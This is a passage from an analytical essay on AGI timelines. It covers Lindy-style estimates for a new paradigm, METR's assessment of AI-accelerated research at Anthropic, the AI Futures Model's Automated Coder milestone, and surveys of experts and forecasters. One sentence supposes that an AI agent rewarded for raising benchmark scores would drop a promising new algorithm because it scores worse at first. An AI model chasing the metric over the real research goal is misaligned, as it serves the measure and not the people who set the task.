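Alexander dates language models to the transformer, so a is 9. With t = 3, the formula gives 9/12, or a 75% chance that a successor takes longer than three years and a 25% chance that it arrives sooner. The chance of a successor reaches 50% after nine years and 75% after 27.

He repeats the calculation for people who think the field went wrong earlier, at deep learning itself, which he dates to 2010. This makes a equal to 16, and the chance of the discovery reaches 25% after about five years. He concludes that needing a new paradigm is no reason to put AGI in the distant future, since even a skeptic should see a fair chance of the discovery by around 2030.

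The argument is useful against the claim that AGI is more than a lifetime away because it needs a new paradigm. As a forecast, it depends almost entirely on the starting date, and Alexander's list of landmarks offers several.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of a successor within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
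| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |

Which row applies depends on how fundamental the missing idea is. One as modest as reasoning training might come next year, while one as fundamental as the step to multilayer networks could take decades.

The random-moment assumption is also doubtful. In 1990 the rule would have worked well for the multilayer perceptron, giving a 47% chance of a successor by 2010, when one arrived. In 1970 it would have given a 50% chance by 1973, 37 years too early. The intervals between landmarks since 1967 are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, which could mean that discoveries are speeding up, or just that people remember recent ones in more detail. If successors instead arrive at a constant rate averaging one every nine years, the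 chance of one is 28% within three years, close to Alexander's 25%, but 95% within 27 years, where his formula gives 75%. So changing the assumption affects the three-year figure much less than the 27-year one, provided nine years is the right timescale.

The 25% estimate also counts any advance as big as the last one, but removing a barrier takes a particular advance. If only half of such advances would remove the barrier, the estimate falls to roughly 12%.

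Alexander considers the objection that later discoveries are harder to make. He replies that fields attract more researchers over time, which has roughly cancelled out the added difficulty, and that AI research has grown unusually fast. He therefore calls the Lindy figure a useful upper bound on the wait. That seems too strong, because if thousands of extra researchers have looked for a successor to the transformer and not found one, that is some evidence that it is hard to find.

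### Could AI agents find it sooner?

Alexander expects AI to speed up the search, and the first serious attempt to measure such an effect inside a leading company came in late 2026. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

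The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the assessment.

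If the doubling is real, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If training compute grows as before, software has to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better software takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, research speed rises with the square root of labor, so labor has to speed up 4- to 9-fold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her rough estimate to 10-fold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12-fold.

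Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he points out that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause but not compute for experiments. If experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast under one model, with no additional help from AI. A company whose researchers became more productive would also have strong reason to give them more chips.

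Tadepalli also doubts the staff reports. He calculates that with even a 7-fold speed-up, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than lose its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. That implies a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold. This figure is a bit low because GPT-5.2 is itself a capable model, and the survey left out whatever it already contributed. Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is higher than 1.3, but he thinks it is not much higher.

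Under Cotra's square-root rule, the search speeds up by the square root of the speed-up in labor, so this dispute affects the Lindy estimate. If the search goes s times as fast, the three-year wait for a 25% chance becomes 3/s years. A tenfold speed-up in labor gives s ≈ 3.2 and a wait of about 11 months. A 1.3-fold speed-up gives s ≈ 1.14 and a wait of about 2.6 years.

Both answers depend on help with today's research carrying over to the search for a new paradigm, and nobody has shown that it does. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic is improving existing kinds of language models on such tasks. A new learning algorithm may score worse than a transformer for some time, so an agent rewarded for raising benchmark scores would tend to drop it. Agents could still help a lot by doing the tedious parts of the search, such as testing neglected ideas at several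 sizes against properly tuned baselines.

Early evidence suggests that models can also choose experiments well. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste (skill in picking directions and learning from experiments) on tasks that a program can check. Epoch AI lists two results that point the other way. A July 2026 report argues that millions of automated researchers could still be limited by the difficulty of dividing up their work and recombining it. In a separate test that month, leading models played the board game *Earthborne Rangers* 30 times without improving. Models that don't learn from repeated attempts would probably struggle to discover continual learning, although the test predates Astra and Fable 5.2.

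### How the AI Futures Model sets a requirement

The AI Futures Model, the most detailed public forecast, starts from a milestone called the Automated Coder rather than from the brain or the loss curve. The Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model then estimates in three ways how much effective compute this milestone requires.

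The original method uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that models complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The forecasters extrapolate the horizon and guess how long it must be for an Automated Coder. That guess is the method's weak point. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut his guess from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The forecasters also aren't sure that any finite horizon is enough.

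The second way uses revenue. The forecasters guess what a company would earn when it has just achieved an Automated Coder, then convert that revenue into a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and the score into effective compute. The leading company's annual revenue has grown about 10-fold for every 15 points on the index, which stands at about 161 and rises about 15 points a year. In the model, the index is a straight-line function of the logarithm of effective compute.

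The third, which they trust most, uses coding speed-up, the factor by which AI makes engineers faster. The full model simulates AI taking over coding tasks as effective compute grows. The forecasters adjust the model until it reproduces today's speed-up and its rate of increase, then see how much effective compute AI needs to do all the tasks alone.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also give a version simple enough to work by hand. It assumes that the speed-up minus 1, the part AI adds, grows exponentially. With a speed-up of u now, U needed, and a doubling time of D months,

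wait = D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median guesses were that the speed-up was already 2-fold, that it needed to reach 20-fold, and that the speed-up minus 1 would double every 5 months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

The least certain input is today's speed-up. Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4-fold in an April survey, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04-fold would lengthen the wait to 44 months, but it comes from a METR study that probably understated the effect because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

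In this model too, a saving would bring the date forward. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a 10-fold gain above trend equals about 11 months of progress, so May 2028 would become June 2027. But the model doesn't allow for a barrier, because it assumes that continued growth in effective compute, with new ideas arriving at their usual rate, eventually automates all coding. That looks reasonable for coding, since a program can check so much of the work. It is less safe for everything else, and the model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly. Kokotajlo is mostly unconvinced by claims about limits to deep learning, but he considers continual learning and data efficiency plausible limits.

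### What forecasters expect now

In August, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so his median is not precise to the month.

METR's assessment then shifted their forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that it implies AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times the historical pace. Even the most aggressive settings in August had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. They wrote the update in a hurry and warn that it may contain errors.

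Their forecasts for broader ability are closer to what AGI means here, and so is the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the average from the forecasting site Metaculus but cautions that the site's definition isn't good.

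| Forecast | What counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows down |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | Four conditions set by the site | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same as the experts below | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
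| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than 5 times the human cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The dates in the last two rows are forecasts of when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be well after somebody builds it. The cost limit excludes an AGI that costs $1,000 an hour to run. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, the date by which the experts give AGI a 50% chance moves to about 2057, by interpolation between the published quartiles.

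The panel has underestimated the pace of AI progress on nearer-term questions. In the spring survey, the experts' median forecast for METR's time horizon at 80% reliability was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd, a panel member, found that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress over the past 18 months, superforecasters more so. In a larger survey of AI researchers from December 2024, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize standing was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. This is a reason to move the experts' dates somewhat earlier, although being wrong about mathematics doesn't make them wrong about whole occupations.

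If effective compute keeps growing at today's rate, a high compute requirement is unlikely to delay AGI until 2050. At 12-fold a year, effective compute would rise by a factor of about 10^26 in 24 years. Hardly anyone thinks AGI needs that much more, so forecasters with such late dates presumably expect a large slowdown in growth, a barrier, or a long delay before AI can do whole jobs. If growth did continue at 12-fold a year, a 1,000-fold saving would move their date by less than three years. But if a missing idea would otherwise delay AGI until 2050, finding it in 2030 could bring the date forward by well over a decade.
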